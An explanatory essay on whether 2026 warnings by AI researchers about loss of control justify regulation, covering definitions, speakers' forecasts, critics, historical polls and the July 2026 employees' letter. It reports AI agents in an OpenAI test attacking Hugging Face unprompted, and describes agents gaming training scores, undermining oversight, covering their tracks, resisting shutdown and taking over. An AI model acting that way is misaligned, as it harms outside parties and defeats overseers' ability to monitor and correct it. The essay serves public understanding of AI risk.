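# Do AI scientists' warnings about loss of control justify substantial regulation now?

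## Who is warning about loss of control, and what do they claim?

Loss of control means that artificial intelligence (AI) systems act outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very difficult or impossible. The idea dates back to at least 1951, when Alan Turing predicted that AI would eventually take control from humans (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Associated Press).

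Warnings about loss of control moved from specialist circles into general politics in September 2026. In a single week, the chief scientist of OpenAI, the chief executive of Anthropic and three researchers with ties to those companies publicly warned that the industry might lose control of what it builds. Both companies make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In November one of the researchers, Paul Christiano, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Other well-known scientists think that such forecasts are guesswork, or that the dangers of AI are real but fall far short of human extinction. Governments have to decide whether to impose legal requirements on the companies while scientists still disagree.

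### What counts as loss of control

The usual reference is the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the scientific evidence published in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100 independent experts. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, the report describes scenarios in which AI systems develop the ability to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, then operate outside anyone's control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives a similar list that also includes hiding actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

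Misuse differs from loss of control because a person who misuses AI stays in control of it and does harm on purpose. Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, very likely working for the Chinese state, had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. The AI served the hackers' aims, so giving them better control of it would not have protected the targets.

Ordinary malfunction is closer to loss of control. AI systems fabricate information, write flawed code and give misleading medical advice. As Computer Weekly notes, the Report groups loss of control with these reliability failures, separately from malicious use. The grouping makes sense because in both cases a system does something nobody wanted. But people have not lost control if they can notice the fault, switch the system off and repair the damage without excessive sacrifice.

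In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a large group of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) on cybersecurity problems when the agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company whose platform hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to do this. Nearly every later warning cites the incident. By the definition above, it was a serious malfunction but not a loss of control, because the economic damage was minimal and OpenAI contained the agents. Definitions vary elsewhere, though, and a loose one lets people raise false alarms over any such incident. Without an agreed threshold, it is also hard to settle which events would count as early signs of an actual loss of control.

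### Five claims inside one warning

Someone who warns that AI will soon escape human control with terrible results, and that governments must therefore step in, has made five claims at once:

1. *Possibility*: engineers can build AI systems that are able to escape human control.
2. *Timing*: such systems will arrive soon, within months or a few years.
3. *Failure of control*: people will not manage to keep control of them.
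4. *Catastrophe*: the result will be mass death, or the end of human self-government.
5. *Action*: governments should act now.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A model's exam score may bear on timing, for example, and leave it entirely open whether control would fail. People often compress the claims about fact into a single number, their p(doom): an informal probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. For loss of control, the number is a product:

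P(catastrophe by some date) = P(arrival by that date) × P(control fails, given arrival) × P(catastrophe, given that control fails)

Possibility has no factor of its own, because a system that arrives must have been possible. Suppose Ada is 90% sure that such systems will arrive within ten years, sees a 15% chance that control then fails, and thinks a failure would have a 75% chance of being catastrophic. Ben puts arrival at only 20%, but thinks control would then have a 70% chance of failing, and that a failure would have a 70% chance of being catastrophic. Both put the overall risk at about 10%, but different developments would reassure them. A breakthrough in controlling AI could make Ada only slightly more sure that such systems will arrive, but it could remove nearly all of her fear. Ben would be most reassured by a slowdown in AI progress.

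The formula doesn't cover whether to act, which depends on what a rule would cost, whether it would work and who would write it. A person can think a disaster unlikely and still want rules in place early, or think it likely and expect the available laws to do no good.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist spoke first, on 6 September, three days after the company introduced GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that early results with reasoning models convinced him one night in mid-2023 that he would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime. He also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer", a passage quoted in Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. Alignment is the work of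 making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

On 8 September news broke that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, was resigning from Anthropic. He accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and his post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and was not resigning, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

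Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation on 9 September. He co-invented the training method that made modern chatbots practical and later headed safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Three days later Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a slowdown had made little sense to him in 2023, but that the events of the summer had changed his mind.

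The Hinton Lectures followed on 9 to 11 November at the Metro Toronto Convention Centre. The AI Safety Foundation organises the series, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who co-founded it, introduced the speaker. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), a report from the second evening, confirms that Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", a remark that was quoted worldwide. He stressed that he was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

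### How soon, and by what route

All of these people accept that loss of control is possible. Most of them base their views about timing on one mechanism, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Christiano explains in his September statement that once AI can do all of AI research, every improvement in training or algorithms also gives the company better or more AI researchers. That feedback may be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and the limited supply of computing power, which usually slow progress. The result would be an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. He thinks the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the near-decade since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

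The argument is weakest on whether the loop will close soon, and he acknowledges this. OpenAI had predicted that AI capable of fully automating AI research might exist within 18 months. His own estimate ranged from several months to several years, and he called the evidence on the strength of the feedback very uncertain. By November, his confidence in a sustained acceleration had risen from about 50% to about two thirds in two months, again based on data he described as weak (Infobae, *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto*, 2026). Amodei believes that the loop has already started and has driven a sharp acceleration since roughly the summer. Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement in a few years based on internal results, according to Mowshowitz's paraphrase in *An Alien Mind* (2026), a commentary that shares the essay's title.

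The dates in these warnings refer to different events. Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", as quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. He also said that some people in the industry believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, about four years from now, while his own 10% estimate for extinction covers the next ten years. Amodei's forecast of six to 12 months is about one kind of cyberattack. Before the lectures, Christiano told reporters there was a "real chance" that within six to 18 months AI systems would be so capable that humanity could hardly prevail if they turned against it, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. His forecast is about capability and leaves open whether any system would turn against humanity.

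### Why control would fail

The argument that AI agents might turn against people starts from how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, developers score an agent's behaviour and adjust the agent so that it earns higher scores. Christiano argues that this could produce agents that pursue the score, or something correlated with it, in ways nobody intended, such as by undermining human oversight, acquiring resources and covering their tracks. Researchers had long treated this as a theoretical possibility, but he thinks the public incidents of 2026 show that it is more than that. The introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the published transcript of his lectures (Christiano, 2026), adds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

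Companies now have weaker models supervise stronger ones and read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but Christiano told the Toronto audience that neither remedy has yet proved effective. This supports the modest claim that nobody can currently vouch for control of much stronger systems, but it doesn't show that control will fail. Pachocki, in his remark about the labs, and Hubinger, in admitting that Anthropic has no plan, make the modest claim. Only Christiano states the stronger one outright, saying he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment.

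Amodei bases his case on the Hugging Face attack. In his interpretation, the agents behaved as a fanatically devoted collective, some of them sacrificing themselves for the group's success, and only their limited ability kept the damage small. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His inference depends on capability continuing to grow at its present rate and on the misbehaviour surviving the fixes that companies make in the meantime. His essay argues for the growth at some length. Its main evidence that the misbehaviour will persist is that similar but milder incidents occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

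### How bad it would be

Coxon and Hubinger spoke of extinction. Christiano spoke in Toronto of takeover. By this he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the decisions on Earth, and that you, he or Donald Trump would have as little hope of stopping them as a private citizen has of stopping the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after, but he would still count it as a takeover, and as the end of human self-determination, if everyone lived. Pachocki worries about the loss of human agency and about an extreme concentration of power among the few people who operate the most powerful computers, though the second is a different risk from loss of control. Amodei's botnet would do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage at first, and more later.

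The difference between extinction and catastrophe matters for policy. To kill everyone, an AI system would have to reach people everywhere and overcome the survivors' response. Killing a million people would require far less, and most governments would consider a catastrophe of that size ample reason to pass a law. The case for regulation therefore doesn't depend on predicting extinction, and evidence against extinction only slightly weakens it.

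Loose reporting adds to public misunderstanding of what people claimed. Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. This means that, over the rest of their lives, AI is more likely to kill them than any other single cause, such as heart disease. The probability could still be 50% or lower, and the claim sets no date. Antena 3's Romanian news report *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* presented the remark as a warning that many people would most likely die in the near future.

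In September he estimated the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and called the figures a statement of subjective belief. In November he told a podcast that the risk of a takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026) reported this under the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. But his September figure of 4% was already closer to 10% than to 1% when measured by ratio, so it is hard to tell from this remark whether his estimate had risen at all. He also said that the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI by the fastest and easiest route, which he hopes the industry will not take.

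| Speaker | Timing | Failure of control | Outcome | What governments should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Self-improvement in a few years | Current methods fall short | Lost human agency, concentrated power | Coordinate internationally, enforce safety standards |
| Coxon | Possibly by the end of 2027 | Companies race on regardless | Extinction, 10% within ten years | Not part of the reported warning |
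| Hubinger | Within ten years | No plan for superintelligence | Extinction, over 10% | Not part of the reported warning |
| Christiano | Within three years, possibly one | Expected, without better alignment | Takeover; most people could die | Coordinate at home and abroad |
| Amodei | Six to 12 months for a dangerous swarm | Possible if safeguards lag | Vast economic damage, then worse | Require outside evaluators, support a slower pace |

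Christiano comes closest to making all five claims. The extinction figures that drew the largest audience came with no reported proposal for governments, while Amodei's detailed plan is based on a forecast well short of extinction. Anyone who uses Hubinger's number to justify Amodei's plan is making a new argument and has to defend combining the two.

### Where the critics disagree

Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and one of the most cited researchers in the field, regards any p(doom) as a wild guess and considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as Axios quotes him. He has argued for years that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the warnings are wrong about timing but could still be right about possibility, because he expects other designs to reach human-level intelligence eventually.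 He has also long objected to leaving AI in the hands of a few companies. This objection matters for regulation because a rule that only the largest firms can satisfy might produce the concentration of power it was supposed to prevent.

The best reply to his argument about language models is that they could still speed up the research that finds a better design, even if he is right about their limits. Christiano points to mathematics, where he thinks AI made more progress in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and asks what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. He grants that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power. So the analogy makes a fast acceleration plausible but doesn't make it the expected outcome.

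Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has persistently criticized the industry's claims about what its models can do. He told Business Insider that AI could amplify serious risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but that he saw no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out. His objection applies directly to Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings. It hardly applies to Amodei's, since the botnet Amodei describes is a cyberattack, and it doesn't support the view that AI needs no rules.

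The International AI Safety Report is more cautious than either camp. Its writers found early signs of some relevant capabilities in the systems they assessed, though not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". The finding about capabilities dates from February, before the attack on Hugging Face and before GPT-6 Astra, so it cannot establish what December's models can do. The judgement about ambiguity is less dated. Even Hinton, who puts the chance of extinction between 10% and 20%, told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

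Some critics question the motives of those giving the warnings. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a planned stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and some readers took it for marketing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei wants to slow a race that his own company is winning. Commercial interest is a good reason to distrust a company's plan to supervise itself, but a poor reason to think the risk is small. Karpf rejects Amodei as a messenger, yet he calls the present race among unencumbered companies a recipe for the worst possible outcomes and wants stronger outside rules than Amodei does.

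A more practical problem is that outsiders are being asked to act partly on data they cannot see. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that shares Pachocki's worries, asked OpenAI to release "far more information" about what had alarmed it, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm on AI* (2026). Christiano made a similar complaint in Toronto. He said three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had spent weeks inside Anthropic examining private data and had reached a conclusion similar to his about the pace of progress, but could not publish the results.

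### What "substantial" regulation means

The word "regulation" is used for proposals with almost nothing in common. That same September, President Trump played down the need to check AI development while acknowledging a need for some regulation, and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. Here, regulation counts as substantial if it imposes binding duties that give someone outside the company the legal power to delay, block or forbid the development of an AI system.

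A disclosure requirement alone fails the test, because it obliges companies to publish what they do but leaves them free to do it. In January 2026 Amodei still held that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation", as SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him. Such a law can be useful, since it would answer part of Calvin's complaint, but a company that discloses an alarming test result may still carry on with the next training run.

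Amodei's September plan could amount to substantial regulation, depending on how governments enforce it. Its first step gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to each company so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic adopted this step voluntarily and asked governments to require it of the other companies. Even as a legal requirement, it would amount to inspection, and it would be substantial only if an inspector's findings could stop a project. The next step, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, would be substantial if governments enforced it. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* points out that an earlier Anthropic policy paper went further in one respect,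 arguing for government authority to intervene in the deployment of dangerous systems. By November, Amodei had moved on to principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

Christiano's most drastic request was that AI companies stop improving their training algorithms "right now". He said on the podcast that their security is too weak to keep a thief from taking the results and racing ahead. He thought fixing it would take at least some months and possibly a year, and he admitted that few people share his view. A voluntary stop would slow development more than any disclosure law, but it would not be regulation, since a company could resume whenever it liked.

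## How have AI scientists' views on when to worry changed?

Calls to slow AI down immediately are recent. The scientists who first described the danger of losing control of AI were thinking of a distant future, or looked forward to the machines that would pose the danger. For decades afterwards, few researchers asked when to start worrying, because attempts to build human-level machines kept failing.

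### Early warnings and failed forecasts

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, predicted that machines would take control because they would learn from experience and in time outstrip people. He made the argument on The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme. In another BBC talk that year, he said that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He thought that was near enough to cause some anxiety, but he proposed no remedy.

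In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that people might lose control of a machine because it could act too fast for them to step in once they noticed that they had given it the wrong purpose. They would therefore have to get the purpose right beforehand.

In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design still better machines. He called the result an intelligence explosion and thought it more likely than not before 2000. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He gave the problem of control only half a sentence, saying that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it in check.

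Other founders of the field made bolder forecasts but didn't warn of any danger. Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Both were badly wrong. Funders lost patience in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and many researchers learned to keep quiet about human-level machines. After that, anyone who warned about such machines seemed to be repeating Simon's mistake of expecting them too soon.

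That is only partly fair. Simon and Minsky were optimists who expected useful machines, and they were wrong about when those machines would arrive. Their record has no bearing on whether people could control such a machine once it existed. But it is a good reason to distrust confident dates from anyone, including people who warn about AI.

### Mars and the AAAI Fellows

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, revived the subject in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*, and this time well-known AI researchers argued back. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The joke contains a serious argument. Nobody has set foot on Mars, so a plan for crowding there would be guesswork, and the planners would be neglecting problems they could already solve.

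Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the leading AI textbook, instead compared AI development to a project to move humanity to Mars without asking what people would breathe there. Companies were spending heavily to build human-level AI, whereas nobody was trying to overpopulate a planet. Russell's comparison addresses the charge of irrelevance but doesn't fully address Ng's practical worry, because a safety researcher in 2015 still had to guess what kind of machine would eventually need controlling.

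Whether it is too early to start depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the machines arrive:

latest safe start = arrival date − time needed to prepare

Two advocates of safety research argued in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that this research should begin even though they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They thought the research would take several decades, as managing climate change does. By their reasoning, if human-level AI is 40 years away and learning to control it takes 30, work has to begin within ten years.

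Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wanted data on what experts believed. In March 2016 the AAAI, a scholarly society for AI researchers, sent an anonymous poll on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for significant contributions, usually over at least ten years. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41%) replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes the poll in detail.

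| Answer | Replies | Etzioni's reading | Dafoe and Russell's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | Foreseeable | Expect it |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 (7.5%) | Foreseeable | Expect it |
| In more than 25 years | 54 (67.5%) | Beyond the foreseeable horizon | Expect it |
| Never | 20 (25%) | Beyond the foreseeable horizon | Do not expect it |

Etzioni published the results that September under a headline announcing that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years off as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he counted 74 of the 80 Fellows as agreeing with him. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, because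 60 of the 80 expected it at some point. Both totals consist mostly of the 54 people who chose "in more than 25 years", including Russell, who was astonished to find himself counted among the unworried.

Dafoe and Russell mainly complained that Etzioni, unlike Bostrom, had never asked researchers about a threat. Bostrom surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also argued that a risk can be distant and still important, as with climate change. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

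Dafoe and Russell were right about the poll, but "inevitable" goes too far in the other direction. Etzioni asked when superintelligence would come, so a Fellow who thought it merely likely couldn't say so. The largest group may also include people who expected it in 2045 and people who expected it in 2500, and they could sensibly disagree about whether to begin work in 2016. Dafoe and Russell also oversimplify the history a little. They wrote that, to their knowledge, none of the early figures who pointed to the risk, including Good and Minsky, had ever called superintelligence imminent. But Good expected it within 35 years, and Minsky thought human-level AI was a generation away.

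The poll is decent evidence for the more modest claim that hardly any of the Fellows who replied thought superintelligence was close. None expected it by March 2026, which turned out to be correct. In a friendly published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He didn't address how long preparation would take.

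Some researchers doubted there was anything to prepare for. In 2016, a panel of academics wrote in the AI100 report, a Stanford-based study of AI's prospects, that superhuman robots were probably impossible. Russell, in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, was surprised to hear this from people whose field was trying to build intelligent machines.

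### Why there may be no fire alarm

Ng and Etzioni did not say what would persuade them that it was time to worry. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that nothing would persuade them in time. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep advanced AI safe. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI with the broad abilities of a human mind.

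He starts from a psychology experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill in a questionnaire in a room and let smoke seep in. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Each student tried to look calm, saw the others looking calm, and concluded that there was no emergency.

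A fire alarm breaks this deadlock by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thinks most people misunderstand how this works, since an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, because most alarms are false. He predicted that there would never be a comparable alarm for AGI. There would be signs of its approach, but experts would always be able to argue about them. When a computer won at chess, for instance, people could conclude that chess was easier than they had thought.

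The rest of his essay explains why experts would keep disagreeing. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that progress depends on the few people who know the most, so the problem will look unsolved to everyone else until very late. He also describes a conference where eminent researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that AI would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Within months a new method raised the best score from between 50%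 and 60% to about 70%.

One commenter in MetaFilter's 2017 discussion of Yudkowsky's essay said that AI had the opposite problem, having been ten years away for longer than the commenter had been alive. Wright and Fermi are hand-picked cases, and a fair sample would include technologies that experts called distant and that stayed distant, such as fusion power. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this objection. He accepts that people also said flight was decades away when it was, and claims only that a technology feels equally distant whether it is decades away or near. But if experts can't tell that AGI is far off, they can't tell that it is near either. He says himself that confident forecasts rarely work more than a year or two ahead, so his essay doesn't support predictions that AGI will arrive in a particular year.

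Another reader replied that a lack of visible signs is still evidence, though weak, that nobody has a powerful system hidden in a laboratory. This is correct, so outsiders should adjust their estimates as signs appear or fail to appear, but they can't infer from them how much warning they will get.

One reader raised the objection most useful to a government, which was that people obey fire alarms because schools drilled them to. If so, a society could choose a milestone in advance, even a fairly arbitrary one, and agree on what to do when AI reaches it. Yudkowsky had shown at most that no alarm would arise by itself. The history since then suggests that people have to agree before AI reaches the milestone. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* recounts that many people had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art or driving as the sign that AGI was imminent. AI systems passed all of these milestones,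 and few people took any of them as the signal.

### The turn of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023. Within days the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training more powerful models. According to the copy on Longterm Wiki, the letter listed "loss of control of our civilization" as a danger alongside propaganda and the automation of jobs. Elon Musk was among the signers, but the leading laboratories did not pause.

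On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had helped invent the methods behind modern AI, so critics could not easily dismiss him as uninformed. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. Hinton had changed his mind about the date, but he had no new argument for why control would fail. He could have made the same case in 2013 using Wiener's argument. That argument becomes urgent when the time left is shorter than the time needed to prepare.

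Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a 22-word statement urging the whole world to prioritise lowering the chance that AI wipes out humanity. It named pandemics and nuclear war as dangers on a similar scale. CryptoCraft's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, a repost from MIT Technology Review, lists Hinton, his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signers. The statement gave no date, probability or policy, which made it easy to sign but hard to base policy on. Even so, it made the concern more respectable to voice. According to Asterisk's *Why Worry?*, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, was soon speaking of an existential risk, while critics were calling such fears hysteria and science fiction.

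These events count partly against Yudkowsky. In 2017 he predicted that the heads of major research groups would still be writing articles about why such fears were foolish when all but the last piece of AGI was in place. Instead, two of the most powerful signed a statement about extinction. Concern became respectable even though there was no agreed alarm. But he was right that experts would go on arguing. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He had seen the same models as they had and remained unconvinced.

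The demands grew in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Etzioni had taken expert doubt as a reason not to worry, but under the 2025 wording it would keep the ban in place.

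### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, people who build frontier models published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Pachocki, Amodei, Hubinger and Coxon signed it weeks before their September warnings.

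The signers wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing development deliberately. They wanted the option of a pause, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) got this wrong in its headline. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause.

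They make the same argument as the 2014 World Economic Forum article, except that they think there may be much less time to prepare. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, wrote beside her signature that nobody can safely invent a pacing mechanism in the middle of a crisis, so governments and companies have to build and test it beforehand. The 2014 writers thought they had decades, whereas Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts considered an intelligence explosion plausible within two years.

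The number of signatures is hard to interpret. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, passes on a rough calculation from LinkedIn staff numbers that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening, or about 4% of the three together. Those who hadn't signed by then didn't necessarily disagree with the letter. The list includes recruiters and sales staff, so it is not a poll of scientists, though the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines also signed. The signatures show that many senior people at rival companies agree on a cautious request. They don't establish the strong consensus that Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, described to Fortune.

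The signers also held quite different views. The copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) includes 70 comments. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield didn't think the pace was dangerous yet. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that any new powers would not be "expansive or excessive". Mowshowitz sees this breadth as the letter's great merit, because people who disagree about the danger could still endorse preparation.

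Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, thought the wording was far too soft. If engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapse, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the bridge's potential for better commutes. His comparison works if the lower figure is well founded. Engineers calculate a bridge's chance of collapse from known loads and materials, while the figures for AI are mostly personal judgement. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how certain anyone should be, though his complaint about tone is fair.

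### What changed minds?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the momentum behind pacing to a summer of unsettling leaps in capability. Many signers gave the same reason. Matthew Rahtz of Google had evaluated AI capabilities for three years and still found the recent pace shocking. Alex Cloud of Anthropic had written his own code a year earlier and now only gave instructions to Claude, the company's AI model. Walker Smith of Meta cited the attack on Hugging Face. Hinton's change of mind in 2023 and Amodei's after the summer of 2026 fit this pattern. These people reported surprise at things they had seen first-hand, which is better evidence than a general mood.

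Progress in AI capabilities explains scientists' changing timelines better than it explains their worry. Bostrom and Russell were worried before any of these systems existed, and LeCun has watched the same progress without becoming alarmed. Better models are evidence that powerful AI may come sooner, but whether that frightens an observer depends on what they already believe about whether such AI can be controlled.

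Growing social acceptance of concern about AI also played a part. When Russell published *Human Compatible*, a book on keeping AI under control, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treated its existence as proof that top scientists now found the subject worth a book. Doubters also became a subject of study. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compared them with sceptics in other areas of science and suggested ways to reduce scepticism among AI researchers. Social acceptance lets people say what they already think, but it can also make doubt embarrassing, so a rise in publicly expressed concern partly reflects which opinion has become safer to voice.

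John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed the 2026 letter to help establish common knowledge about the possible need to coordinate. Yudkowsky had described the purpose of a fire alarm in almost the same words. Although OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, some signers still did not seem to feel free to voice concern publicly, and 267 of the first 1,134, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

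The largest difference between 2016 and 2026 may be who was speaking. Etzioni polled academics with long careers, while the letter came from employees of companies trying to build the most capable AI they could, and people who expect little from AI seldom take such jobs. Nearly half of the first signers worked at Anthropic, whose founders started it largely out of concern about safety. Several prominent signers had not changed sides. In 2016 Amodei, Schulman, Chris Olah and Christiano wrote a paper on practical safety problems with two others, and Yudkowsky cited it a year later as proof that useful work was already possible. Amodei, Schulman and Olah signed the letter in July 2026, and Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in November. By then they had worked on the problem for a decade, and Amodei had gone from researcher to chief executive.

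So the letter can't show how many AI scientists have changed their minds. Hinton and Amodei did so publicly and explained why, but they are only two people. Etzioni's poll was anonymous, so nobody can ask the same 80 Fellows again and compare their answers. To find out whether opinion across the field has changed, someone would have to ask comparable groups of researchers the same question in different years.

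## What probabilities do AI researchers give when asked?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has come closest to making that comparison. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024 and kept nearly all the questions the same. The 5% or 10% chance of human extinction that headlines attribute to AI researchers usually comes from these surveys.

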